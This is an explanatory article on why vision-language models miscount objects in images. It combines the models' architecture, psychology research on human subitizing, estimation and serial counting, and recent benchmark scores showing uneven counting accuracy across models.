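# Why vision-language models miscount, and what uneven competence means for oversight

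## What does it mean for a vision-language model to count?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic work this way when a user uploads a photograph and asks about it. Counting the things in a photograph is among the simplest tasks a user can request, but many of these models still get it wrong.

*Zooming without Zooming v2* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture of a blister pack with a yellow rubber band across it. The pack holds ten tablets in two columns of five. When asked how many tablets there were, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, divided the pack at the rubber band, gave two tablets for the part above it and four for the part below, and answered 6. It added correctly, but the numbers it added were wrong. A version of the same model that the researchers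 had retrained described two columns and five rows, and answered 10. The researchers chose this example because their training fixed it, so it doesn't show how often either model errs.

The question comes from *CountQA*, a test set that Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues (2025) built from 1,001 of their own photographs of everyday scenes. The true number is not in dispute, because they counted the objects on the spot, where they could walk around and look behind things.

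### From the photograph to the answer

The model first cuts the image into small squares called patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) made this approach work at scale in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. An image of H × W pixels, cut into patches P pixels on a side, yields HW/P² patches. The model turns each patch's pixel values into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the patch's position in the image. The network then handles patches much as a language model handles words.

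The vision encoder does this work by passing the vectors through many layers. In each layer, every vector takes in information from the others, so a vector that at first represented only a patch of white and silver can end up representing part of a tablet in a foil pack.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Google's Gemma 3. An image of 896 × 896 pixels, divided into patches of 14 × 14, becomes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. The model then averages neighboring vectors to produce 256 visual tokens, the vectors that its language part receives. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family uses a finer grid. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder output into one visual token, so with 16-pixel patches each token covers a square 32 pixels wide. The same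 image would give 784 tokens. Neither grid follows the outlines of the tablets, so one tablet can spread over several tokens, and two small ones can share a token.

A connector sits between the encoder and the language model. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) describes two dominant designs. A projection converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model expects, and in its simplest form keeps one vector for every patch. A resampler instead draws information from the whole image into a fixed number of vectors, 64 in one well-known early system, so a picture of three tablets gets as many vectors as a picture of three hundred. Tamarapalli and colleagues suspect that even a simple projection discards spatial detail that a model needs to tell crowded objects apart, though they did not test this.

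The language model then receives the visual tokens along with the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier Alibaba model, image vectors enter the context just as word vectors do. The language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece to the answer, and repeats. It produces the number 10 the same way it produces the word "tablets".

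A few recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling feed patches of pixels to the language model after only light processing. But Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the early layers of both models behave much like an encoder. In Gemma-4 12B, the accompanying text barely affects how the first 12 layers process an image.

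In a vision-language model, the total has to come from the same general-purpose computation that produces the rest of the sentence. No component in this path keeps a running total or marks a tablet as done, and no loop runs once per object. By contrast, many older counting programs detect each object of the requested kind, and ordinary code then adds up the detections. These programs make mistakes too. In *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025) found purpose-built counters that included the squares of a checkerboard background in the total.

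That does not make counting impossible, since a network can learn in training to compute things that nobody built into it. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Give the Model a Finger*. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the exact total for all 50 pictures of up to 60 dots or simple shapes, and for 52 of 100 photographs with 8 to 80 objects.

### Captions, chain of thought and hidden reasoning

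Most vision encoders learn from pictures that already come with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the encoder CLIP to match the captions in a batch to their images, using 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. SigLIP 2, the encoder Qwen3-VL builds on, learned partly from a similar matching task. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) drew the training data from a collection of 10 billion images.

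This kind of pretraining (the broad first round of training) rewards an encoder for registering what a picture shows. *CountVideoBench* (2026) notes that it offers almost no instruction about how many things are there. Developers can add such instruction later. Qwen3-VL's training data, for example, included three types of counting exercise, which called for the total alone, a box around each object, or a point on each object.

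Chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Because a language model takes its own earlier output as input, it can use these steps as scratch paper. The sum 2 + 4 = 6 was a short chain of thought. It also shows the method's limit, since a correct step still gives a wrong result if a number that went into it is wrong.

Hidden reasoning is the same sort of text, but the provider shows the user only the answer. Jia and colleagues asked each model for only a single number. Gemini 3.7 Flash still used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens (pieces of text) per answer, and 3,146 for pictures of 150 dots. The Qwen models used none. Two models can therefore both "answer directly" after very different amounts of reasoning, which matters when comparing their scores.

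### Four tasks that involve number

The word "counting" covers several tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Naming a total means giving the number of items in the image, as in the question about the tablets. Below, "counting" means this task, and "enumeration" means finding the exact number by any process.

Comparing two quantities means judging only whether they are equal or which is larger. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from naming totals, using a very small model trained from scratch. The model learned to count black stones in pictures of Go boards, but never saw a board with more than 49. It also learned to count up to 99 characters in text. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it never named the right total, although it counted the same quantities perfectly in text.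 When the researchers showed it one of these boards beside a list of characters and asked whether the two held the same number, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparisons were far from perfect, but the model clearly had some usable information about quantities it could not name.

Locating each item means pointing to every tablet or drawing a box around it. This requires individuation, which is registering each item as a separate thing before counting. A person who has pointed at everything once has nearly finished counting, but a model's total can differ from the number of items it has located. Jia and colleagues gave their models a tool that draws a numbered tag at any spot the model chooses. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags on a photograph of 25 apples, every one of them on an apple, and answered 24, so its total matched its tags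 even though it had missed an apple. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, by contrast, gave a total that differed from its number of tags in about a third of its runs. Oddly, when models gave totals that differed from their number of tags, the totals were usually closer to the true count.

Drawing a requested number of items is the reverse of counting them. If a user asks an image generator for seven tablets, any error will be in the picture. A system that draws the wrong number may or may not be able to count the tablets in a photograph, so drawing errors are poor evidence about its ability to state a total.

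### How to score a count

The strictest measure is exact accuracy, the share of images for which the model gives the correct number. If an image shows ten tablets, answers of 9 and 600 both score zero.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the model's answer and the true number, whether the answer is too high or too low. For n images, it is (1/n) Σ |Ĉᵢ − Cᵢ|, where Cᵢ is the true number for image i and Ĉᵢ is the model's answer.

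The signed error for one image is the model's count minus the true count, Ĉᵢ − Cᵢ, and the signed error for a whole test is the average of these differences. A negative average means the model tends to undercount, and a positive average means it tends to overcount.

Suppose a model gives these five invented answers:

| Image | True number | Answer | Signed error | Absolute error | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
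| Cups | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Tablets | 10 | 9 | −1 | 1 | no |
| Keys | 15 | 16 | +1 | 1 | no |
| Eggs | 24 | 22 | −2 | 2 | no |
| Screws | 40 | 42 | +2 | 2 | no |

The absolute errors add up to 6, so the mean absolute error is 6/5 = 1.2. The signed errors add up to zero because the true numbers and the answers both sum to 93, so on average the model neither overcounts nor undercounts. But only one of the five answers is exact, an accuracy of 20%. The model could be good enough for roughly estimating the stock on a shelf, but not for checking whether a patient took yesterday's tablet.

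Hou and colleagues tested models from 2025 on computer-generated scenes of 8 to 40 simple solids. GPT-5's counts were off by 2.07 objects on average and exactly right on only 21% of the images. It tended to overcount scenes with more objects, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet tended to undercount them.

A reader can't work out how often a model counts exactly right from its mean absolute error, or the reverse. On a set of real photographs, Qwen3-VL and the purpose-built counter T2ICount both had a mean absolute error of 3.66, but Qwen3-VL was exact on 23% of the images and T2ICount on 38%. A program that is often exact but occasionally far off can have the same average error as one that is usually a little off.

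Some tests also report relaxed accuracy, which counts near misses as correct. Tamarapalli and colleagues measured how many answers fell within 5% or 10% of the true number. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models they tested in 2025, gave the exact number 42.9% of the time and came within 10% of it 58.3% of the time. These margins make no difference when there are nine or fewer objects, because 10% of nine is less than one object. At least half of the questions in CountQA have a true answer in that range.

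### Good descriptions, wrong numbers

A vision-language model can describe a picture well and still miscount the objects in it. Qwen3.5-4B's reply about a blister pack described the rubber band correctly but missed four of the ten tablets. A person who can describe the pack in that much detail can also count the tablets, so it is natural to take a model's good description as a sign that its count is right too. The two may differ partly because a description leaves more room for guessing. A model can learn in training that tablets usually come in foil, and can then mention foil without relying much on the picture. It cannot learn in training that this particular pack holds ten, which is why *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) treats counting as a test of whether a model's answer really rests on the image.

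A user who catches such a mistake has to decide whether to trust the rest of the reply. Suppose the reply also gave the drug's name and the expiry date printed on the foil. Both might be reliable, because reading print and counting objects are different skills, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Researchers call this uneven, or jagged, competence. But a user who has just seen the model miss four tablets in plain view has no obvious way to tell whether to distrust the expiry date too.

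## How do people count?

A user who doubts a model's answer about the ten tablets can check it by counting them, which takes an adult two or three seconds. Research on how people count goes back to at least 1871, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons tossed black beans into a dish and tried to name at a glance how many had landed there. Burr, Turi and Anobile (2010) describe the experiment in *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources*. Jevons made no mistakes with up to four beans, but he did make them with more, and the spread of his answers grew in proportion to the number of beans.

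Psychologists now call the errorless part of that performance subitizing and attribute the rest to an approximate number system. Jevons gave himself no time for serial counting, which means attending to items one after another and keeping a running total. Adults usually have to count this way to get an exact total for a larger group.

### Small numbers at a glance

In 1949, Kaufman and colleagues showed people dots for a fifth of a second, too briefly to count. People answered quickly, accurately and confidently for up to about six dots. The researchers coined the word "subitizing" for this, from the Latin *subitus*, "sudden". Later researchers put the limit nearer four.

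Mandler and Shebo (1982) were among those who measured how much time each extra item adds when people count a group. In *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, Trick and Pylyshyn (1994) give a figure of 40 to 100 milliseconds per item for groups of fewer than four and 250 to 350 milliseconds for groups of more than four. A graph of response time against number therefore bends upward after about four. It would be a straight line if people counted every group the same way.

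Mandler and Shebo attributed the bend to familiar patterns. One dot is a point, two dots make a line and three usually make a triangle, so people could recognize these shapes much as they recognize letters. But three dots in a row also make a line, and people can still tell at a glance that there are three.

Trick and Pylyshyn proposed instead that vision has about four pointers, which attach to separate objects all at once. They called this stage pre-attentive because it happens before the person directs attention to any one object. A pointer stays on an object as it moves but carries no information about its color or shape. Pelland (2024), who defends the theory in *Subitizing, Visual Indexes, and Attention*, describes a pointer's content as simply "this". To name the number, the person matches the pointers to number words in order, starting from "one", so each extra item adds a little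 time. When there are more items than pointers, the person has to move attention from item to item, which adds much more time per item.

Trick and Pylyshyn (1988) tested this idea in *Spatial attention and subitizing*. Nine graduate students counted the letter O on a screen. When the screen held only O's, each extra O added 71 milliseconds between one and four, and 243 milliseconds between five and eight. The researchers then added other letters. An O stands out immediately among X's, and most of the students could still subitize. Among Q's, the viewer has to check each letter for a tail. Each extra O then added about 294 milliseconds from one to eight, and no student's times showed a change in slope.

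So people can subitize three items only if their vision registers them as separate things without a search. Pelland cites a similar failure with concentric circles, which share a center and are hard to pick out as distinct objects. The theory also fits how people follow moving dots among identical ones. They can usually follow about four, and when an experiment combined this task with subitizing, the more dots people had to follow, the fewer items they could subitize.

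### Estimating larger quantities

When a group is too large to subitize and there is no time to count, people estimate. In *Core systems of number*, Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke (2004) conclude that infants, adults and many other animals share an approximate number system. How well they can tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. Six-month-old infants can tell 8 dots from 16, and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12 or 16 from 24. Ten-month-olds can distinguish quantities in a ratio of 2 to 3, and adults can distinguish 7 to 8. Rats trained to press a lever a certain number of times miss by more when the target number is larger.

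The Weber fraction, w, expresses this imprecision as one number. If a person estimates many displays of n items, the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of their typical distance from the average) is about w × n. In *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (2008), Revkin, Piazza and colleagues measured w in 18 adults by asking them which of two groups had more dots, and found an average of 0.18.

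With that value, estimates of 10 items have a standard deviation of 0.18 × 10 = 1.8, so about two thirds of the answers fall roughly between 8 and 12. For 50 items, the standard deviation is 0.18 × 50 = 9, and about two thirds of the answers fall between 41 and 59. The relative error is the same, but exact answers are much rarer for 50 items. If the estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true number, about 22% of them round to 10 when there are 10 items, and about 4% round to 50 when there are 50.

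People tend to underestimate large groups, and their estimates improve when they can look for longer, as Cheyette (2021) notes in the thesis *Making Sense of Number, Bit-by-Bit*. In *A serial, foveal accumulator underlies approximate numerical estimation*, Cheyette and Piantadosi (2019) tracked people's eyes while they estimated numbers of dots. The more dots a person looked at directly, the higher the estimate and the smaller the error. A dot in direct view added about twice as much to the estimate as a dot off to the side. People seem to build up their estimates partly from glance to glance, and so come out low if they stop early, rather than estimating the whole scene in one snapshot as many researchers had assumed.

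### Counting one by one

People cannot reliably tell 10 tablets from 9 by estimating, so they need number words and a procedure for using them. Gelman and Gallistel set out five principles of correct counting in *The Child's Understanding of Number* (1978).

| Principle | What it requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Every item gets one number word, and only one | A child skips a toy, or counts it twice |
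| Stable order | The number words come in the same order every time | A child counts "one, two, three" and then, on the next try, "one, three, two" |
| Cardinality | The last word gives the number of items in the whole set | A child counts five toys correctly, then answers "three" when asked how many there are |
| Abstraction | The same procedure works for any collection of things | A child refuses to count a cup and two spoons together |
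| Order irrelevance | The total does not depend on where the count starts | A child expects a different total after starting from the middle of the row |

A child who always counts "one, two, six" follows the stable-order principle, even though the words are wrong. Gelman and Gallistel took such lists as a sign that children grasp the principles of counting before they can count correctly.

Karen Wynn's experiments in the early 1990s were evidence against this, at least for cardinality. Wynn asked children to hand over a certain number of toys, a test now called Give-N. Many two- and three-year-olds could recite number words while pointing at toys, but grabbed a handful when Wynn asked for several. A "one-knower" gives one toy on request and an arbitrary handful for any larger number. A "two-knower" can also give two, and so on up to three or occasionally four. After that, children stop learning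 numbers one at a time and work out that counting gives the answer, so they can produce five or six toys on request. Wynn found that this progression takes roughly a year. Researchers still use the test, and *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task* (Wege, Bourque and colleagues, 2025) reviews its history.

In *Cognitive Foundations of Arithmetic*, Carey (2001) argues that the understanding of exact number develops from the ability to track a few individual objects, and probably not from the approximate number system. In her account, children first attach "one", "two" and "three" to groups small enough to track. They then notice that each word in the counting list means one more object than the last, and extend this rule to the rest of the list. The account fits the stages that Wynn found, which stop at about the number of objects a child can track. Children would struggle to learn exact numbers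 by estimating, because seven and eight feel nearly the same.

People who understand counting still lose track. In *Children's Counting and Concepts of Number* (1988), Karen Fuson observed that pointing has to link a word to a moment and that moment to an object. Either link can fail. A child may say two words during one point, or point at a toy without saying anything. The child may also skip a toy or return to one already counted. Toys in a circle are especially hard to count because nothing marks where the count began. Moving each toy aside after counting it solves this problem, because only uncounted toys remain.

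To test whether pointing helps, Alibali and DiRusso (1999) had preschoolers count with gestures, without gestures, and while a puppet pointed for them. The children counted more accurately when either they or the puppet pointed than when nobody did, but they matched number words to objects better when they did the pointing themselves. Pointing therefore seems to help with timing as well as memory.

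Adults also depend on moving from item to item. Pelland describes experiments in which a bright flash leaves an afterimage of dots on the viewer's retina. The afterimage moves with the eyes, so the viewer cannot look from one dot to the next. It can last up to a minute, which would normally be plenty of time to count a dozen dots. People still make unusually many errors when there are more than four dots, but their answers stay accurate for four or fewer.

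When dots come in clusters, adults can take in the number of clusters and the number of dots in each within 150 milliseconds, and then calculate the total. Psychologists call this shortcut groupitizing. It works only if the person sees the clusters correctly.

Errors also grow more slowly with the number of items in serial counting than in estimation. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of skipping or double-counting each item, independently of the others. The chance of a flawless count is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 items and 61% for 50. The standard deviation of the count is √(0.01 × n), or about 0.3 for 10 items and 0.7 for 50, compared with 1.8 and 9 for the estimator with a w of 0.18. Cordes and colleagues (2001) found a similar difference when they asked adults to press a key a given number of times. The spread in the number of presses grew roughly with the square root of the target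 when the adults counted aloud, but in proportion to the target when they had to say "the" at every press, which kept them from counting.

### One system or two?

Everyone agrees that serial counting is a separate procedure. The dispute is about whether subitizing and estimation are separate too.

The simplest one-system theory treats subitizing as very good estimation. If the spread of estimates is w × n, it is small when n is small, so estimates of two or three items might be exact because they rarely stray as far as the next whole number. Trick, Enns and Brodeur (1996) describe a version by Gallistel and Gelman, in which people quickly attach a number word to a small quantity and have to count in words only when their sense of the quantity is too vague.

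Under this theory, a person with a w of 0.18 would name four dots correctly only about half the time, far less often than people actually do. Revkin and colleagues tested the theory directly by having volunteers name groups of 1 to 8 dots in one task and groups of 10, 20 and so on up to 80 in another, always with less than a second to answer. The ratios were the same in both tasks, since 10 is to 20 as 1 is to 2. If only ratios matter, people should subitize 10, 20, 30 and 40. They did not, even after intensive training with feedback, and errors were almost absent for 1 to 4 dots but common at 20 and 30. If one ability were behind both subitizing and estimation, people with a smaller w should also have a larger subitizing range, but they did not.

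Feigenson and colleagues had babies of 10 and 12 months watch an experimenter hide crackers in two buckets, one at a time, and then choose a bucket. The babies preferred two crackers to one and three to two, but chose at random between four and one. If they had used a system that compares ratios, four against one should have been the easiest choice. Feigenson and colleagues attribute the failure to a second system, which tracks individual objects and can hold only three in infants. They leave open whether adults use that system to subitize.

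A more sophisticated one-system theory avoids these problems by dropping the idea that Weber's law applies to small numbers. The two researchers behind the eye-tracking study developed it in 2020. They started from the observation that people need small numbers far more often than large ones. If P(n) is how often a person needs the number n, it falls off roughly as 1/n², so seven comes up about 1/49 as often as one. They then asked how a viewer should perceive quantities in order to make the average squared error as small as possible, given that the viewer can take in only a limited amount of information from each display. The best solution is

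Q(k | n) ∝ P(k) · exp(−P(n)(n − k)² / λₙ),

where Q(k | n) is the probability of perceiving k items when there are n, and the information limit fixes λₙ. For small numbers, which are common, nearly all the probability lands on the right answer. For large numbers, P(n) is small and the curve spreads out, with a standard deviation roughly proportional to 1/√P(n), and therefore to n. Exact answers for small groups and Weber's law for large ones both come out of the same formula.

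The researchers tested this by showing people 1 to 15 dots for between 40 and 640 milliseconds. An average information limit of about 4.2 bits best fitted the answers, which corresponds to a subitizing range of about four. When the display was very short, people made errors even on groups they would normally subitize. A fixed set of four pointers would not by itself produce those errors, although a defender of the pointer theory could reply that attaching pointers to the dots takes time.

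Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024) acknowledge that the 2020 theory did not explain how a person gets a number from an image. In *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, they attribute the limit to memory for where objects are. A viewer forms beliefs about which places hold an object and adds those beliefs up to get the number. The viewer remembers every location when there are few objects, but the memory becomes imprecise when there are many. In their third experiment, 100 people did a location-memory task and a number-estimation task. People who did better on one task generally did better on the other, and the estimated information capacities were indistinguishable between the two.

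Revkin and colleagues' results rule out the theory that people apply Weber's law all the way down to one, but not Cheyette and colleagues' theory, which also predicts a sharp change near four. Cheyette and colleagues describe their theory as an extension of Trick and Pylyshyn's, with a continuous supply of information in place of a fixed set of pointers. Both sides now attribute exactness in small groups to registering individual objects in space. They still disagree about whether that ability comes in whole units and whether estimation needs anything more.

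Some researchers doubt that there is a sharp change to explain. Balakrishnan and Ashby (1991) reanalyzed response times with stricter statistics and found no reliable switch from one process to another for up to six items. This finding is a fair objection to fitting two straight lines to response times, but it does not explain the sudden rise in errors that Revkin and colleagues found when participants had no time to count.

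### Does subitizing need attention?

Distraction can disrupt subitizing, even if the pointers work before attention. In *The role of attention in subitizing*, Railo, Koivisto and colleagues (2008) had people judge which arm of a cross was longer. After a few rounds, between one and six dots appeared near the cross without warning. People reported the number accurately only when there were one or two dots. They did much better once they knew that dots might appear, and better still when judging the number of dots was their main task.

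In *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008) had people estimate quantities while doing a color task. Distraction hurt estimates of both small and large quantities, so they concluded that a single attention-dependent mechanism handles all of them. Burr and colleagues disagree. In their experiments, a demanding second task raised the Weber fraction for two to four dots to 10–15%, about the same as for five to seven dots. Without the second task, people made almost no errors on the small groups, while their performance on the larger ones hardly changed. Burr and colleagues suggest that people use estimation at every quantity, with an additional attention-dependent mechanism for up to about four. They also point out that error rates can mislead because they ignore the size of a miss. Distraction seemed to hurt large groups more when measured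 by error rate, but the spread of answers showed that it hurt small ones.

A 2022 meta-analysis of 22 experiments from fourteen studies found that distraction makes people slower, less accurate and less precise when judging how many items are in a small group. Studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, so the true effect could be smaller, but the claim that people subitize with no attention at all still looks hard to defend. Pelland accepts that attention matters but argues that this is compatible with the pointer theory, since the distracting task may use up some of the pointers. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any loss of accuracy could then be attributed to a shortage of pointers.

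### What to expect from any counter

Subitizing, estimation and serial counting leave different traces in the answers, and researchers can look for those traces in any system that states totals.

A counter that subitizes should be almost perfect up to some small number of items and then get abruptly worse. That number should be lower when the items are hard to tell from their surroundings, like O's among Q's, or when they share a center.

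If a counter estimates, the standard deviation of its answers should grow in proportion to the true number. Telling 20 items from 30 should be about as hard as telling 40 from 60. As the number of items grows, exact answers should become rare well before the answers are far off, and more time to look should help.

Serial counting should take more time, or more steps, for each extra item. Most errors should be small, because they come from skipping an item or counting it twice. The spread of errors should grow more slowly than the number of items. Arranging items in neat rows, pointing at them and moving them aside should reduce errors. Swapping spoons for cups should make no difference as long as the counter can see each one clearly.

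A counter may also switch between these methods, as people do. But a counter that counts seven objects correctly and miscounts five, or answers 12 for most groups of between 9 and 15, is probably doing something else.

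## How accurately do the models count now?

Published counting scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro range from 0% to 91%. All of them measure exact accuracy, and all of them could be right, because the tests use very different pictures. One test uses photographs with up to ten objects, while another uses canvases packed with roughly a hundred symbols. Scores can also be out of date, since a test published in 2026 may cover only models from 2025, and the best models have improved a lot since then.

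### The early tests

Two of the older test sets are TallyQA (2019) and CountBench (2023). Researchers built CountBench while trying to teach CLIP to count to ten. The first scores on both sets come from systems much older than today's chatbots, so they don't show what a model can do in late 2026.

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) reports a better-known result. The researchers gave four leading models seven tasks with simple geometric shapes, including some that involved counting. The models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

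In one task in *Vision language models are blind* (2024), four models had to count five to nine overlapping circles arranged in two rows, like the Olympic rings. The researchers drew 240 of these pictures, varying circle size, line thickness and resolution, and another 240 with pentagons. They chose overlapping shapes because the models could already count separate circles, so the result was narrower than the paper's title suggests. All four models are now more than two years old.

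CountBench has become too easy to separate strong models from one another. It has about 490 pictures, with two to ten objects each. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 97.4% for Gemini 3 Pro (about 13 pictures missed), 96.5% for Baidu's own ERNIE 5.0, 92.7% for Qwen3-VL in its reasoning mode, 91.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88.9% for GPT-5.

### Harder photographs

CountQA gave a very different impression in 2025. Tamarapalli and colleagues deliberately photographed crowded or cluttered scenes, and scenes where some objects partly hid others. They wrote 1,528 questions about the photographs with the help of a language model. The answers range from 0 to 400 and average 12.1.

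Of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 42.9%, less than half of its 91% on CountBench. OpenAI's o4-mini came second with 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet got 31.1%. Pixtral Large, the best model with freely downloadable weights, got 23.4%, and the weakest model got 8.4%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell as the number of objects rose. It was 60.3% for one to five objects, 44.0% for six to ten, 39.3% for 11 to 20, and 13.9% for more than 50. The number of objects can't be the main reason the model missed about two in five questions in the first group, since those involved at most five objects. Hidden objects probably aren't the main reason either, because the researchers recounted from the photographs to make sure the objects were visible. Some questions did require more than a plain count, such as those asking for the total number of pens and markers in a picture.

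The best models have changed since CountQA appeared, so its 42.9% figure is out of date. It still shows how much a model's score can depend on the choice of photographs.

### General models and purpose-built counters

A company that needs to count things in photographs could also use a program built only for counting. In December 2025, Hou and colleagues compared three such programs with four general models on pictures with up to 40 objects. They tried three ways of prompting most of the general models, and the results below are for whichever prompt worked best.

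The first set of pictures came from FSC-147, a standard collection of photographs in which annotators have marked every object with a dot. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact number for 51% of the pictures. T2ICount, a program built for counting, came second. The other three general models were exactly right on between 20% and 23% of the pictures, and the other two counting programs on 14% and 1%.

The general models had a much clearer advantage on computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact count for 80% of these scenes and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for 61%, while no purpose-built counting program got above 6%. No scene held more than 40 objects, yet the average errors of those programs ranged from 68 to 254, partly because of the checkerboard backgrounds.

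In a third set, FSCD-LVIS, no system got more than 4% right. Hou and colleagues checked the pictures and found that many of the answers used for scoring were questionable. Some objects were cut off at the edge of the photograph, and some categories were not really countable. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models miscounted.

The purpose-built programs had one strength on the FSC-147 photographs, where their average error grew by 0.10 to 0.23 for each additional object, compared with 0.24 to 0.32 for the general models. The purpose-built programs may therefore still be better for dense photographs that resemble their training data.

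*Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026) includes a similar comparison with some newer models. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were off by 5.49 objects on average, compared with 10.82 for the purpose-built counter GeCo and 11.61 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.2 had a larger average error (9.44) than the older GPT-5 (7.81), so a newer version of a model does not always count better.

### More than a hundred objects

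*UNICBench*, presented by Rong, Han and colleagues at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, is a much larger test that covers counting in images, text and sound. The researchers ran 45 models on it, 21 of them on images. The image part has 5,508 questions about 5,300 pictures. Some pictures show a few airplanes, but the crowd pictures average 356 people and the tree pictures average 302 trees.

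InternVL3.5-241B, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, gave the exact number most often, for 21.9% of the questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 20.3%. Only three models came within 20% of the true number more than half the time.

GPT-5 mini had the smallest average error overall, but its error grew with the true count. It was off by an average of 2.1 when the true count was between 1 and 10, by 10.0 between 11 and 100, and by 155 above 100. An average error of 2.1 is high for such small numbers, but a few answers that were far off account for much of it. The average squared error in that range was 65; it would have been about 4 if every answer had been off by 2.1.

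These results describe models from 2025 or earlier. Rong and colleagues set GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini to minimal reasoning to save time and money, and they told every model to reply with only a number and never to refuse. These settings were reasonable for a comparison, but a user who lets GPT-5 reason for longer may get better answers.

Models also miscount in text and audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact answer to 63.3% of the text questions, such as how often a word appears in a document. The highest exact score on the audio questions was 48.0%. The answers to the text questions are mostly small, with a median of 4, so the gap between 63.3% on text and 20.3% on pictures doesn't prove that things are easier to count in text.

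### HoloCount and the jump in dense scenes

*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, July 2026) makes it easier to see which kinds of counting are hard. The test, by researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 2,480 questions in 20 groups. Some groups test plain counting, some test counting objects of a certain color or material, and others test comparing two counts. A few contain difficult pictures or misleading questions.

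The largest Qwen3.5 model had the highest average across the 20 groups, at 76.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 74.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.7%. On plain counts of up to 20 objects, the Qwen model got 92.9%.

It got 74.0% on questions like "How many more apples than oranges?", which require two counts and a subtraction. If a model gets each count right 92.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right about 86% of the time. The rest of the drop could come from the subtraction, from confusing one kind of object with the other, or from harder pictures in that group.

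For the dense group, Deng and colleagues first considered using photographs of crowds. They found many of these too ambiguous to check, so they wrote a program that scattered symbols over a blank canvas. The typical errors suggest that the pictures hold around a hundred symbols each. Results on 100 of these pictures differed enormously:

| Model | Exact | Within 5% | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
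| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 79% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 19% | 32.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 13.8% | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 6% | 32.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 2% | 50.1 |

In these tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never gave the correct count, and its later Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it about half the time. This improvement is the tests' clearest evidence of how quickly claims that models fail at a task can become outdated. Most of the models with downloadable weights were still correct less than 10% of the time.

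When Deng and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to count things that were not in the picture, it correctly answered zero only 55.2% of the time, the lowest score of any model in the test. The small Qwen3-VL-8B got 96.4% of these questions right, even though it counted none of the dense pictures correctly.

### Nine models in October 2026

The most detailed recent results come from Jia and colleagues, who tested nine models in October 2026. The scores below are for direct answers without tools, at low reasoning effort where possible.

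The researchers used 90 photographs each showing 2 to 10 objects, and 100 photographs from FSC-147 each showing 8 to 80. They also used images of black dots on a white background to work out each model's counting range, R80.

| Model | Exact, photos of 2–10 objects | Exact, photos of 8–80 objects | R80 on dots (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 51% | 150 (50–200) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89% | 52% | 150 (100–200) |
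| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 24% | 20 (6–50) |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 22% | 3 (3–20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 23% | 7 (4–9) |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 12% | 7 (3–12) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66% | 25% | 7 (6–9) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 11% | 6 (6–7) |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 14% | 6 (6–15) |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro miscounted the objects in seven of the 90 easier photographs. Four of those photographs showed seven objects, two showed four and one showed six. It made no mistakes on the 30 photographs of eight, nine or ten objects. There were only ten photographs for each number, so this pattern could be chance, but it suggests the model had trouble with particular pictures rather than with larger numbers.

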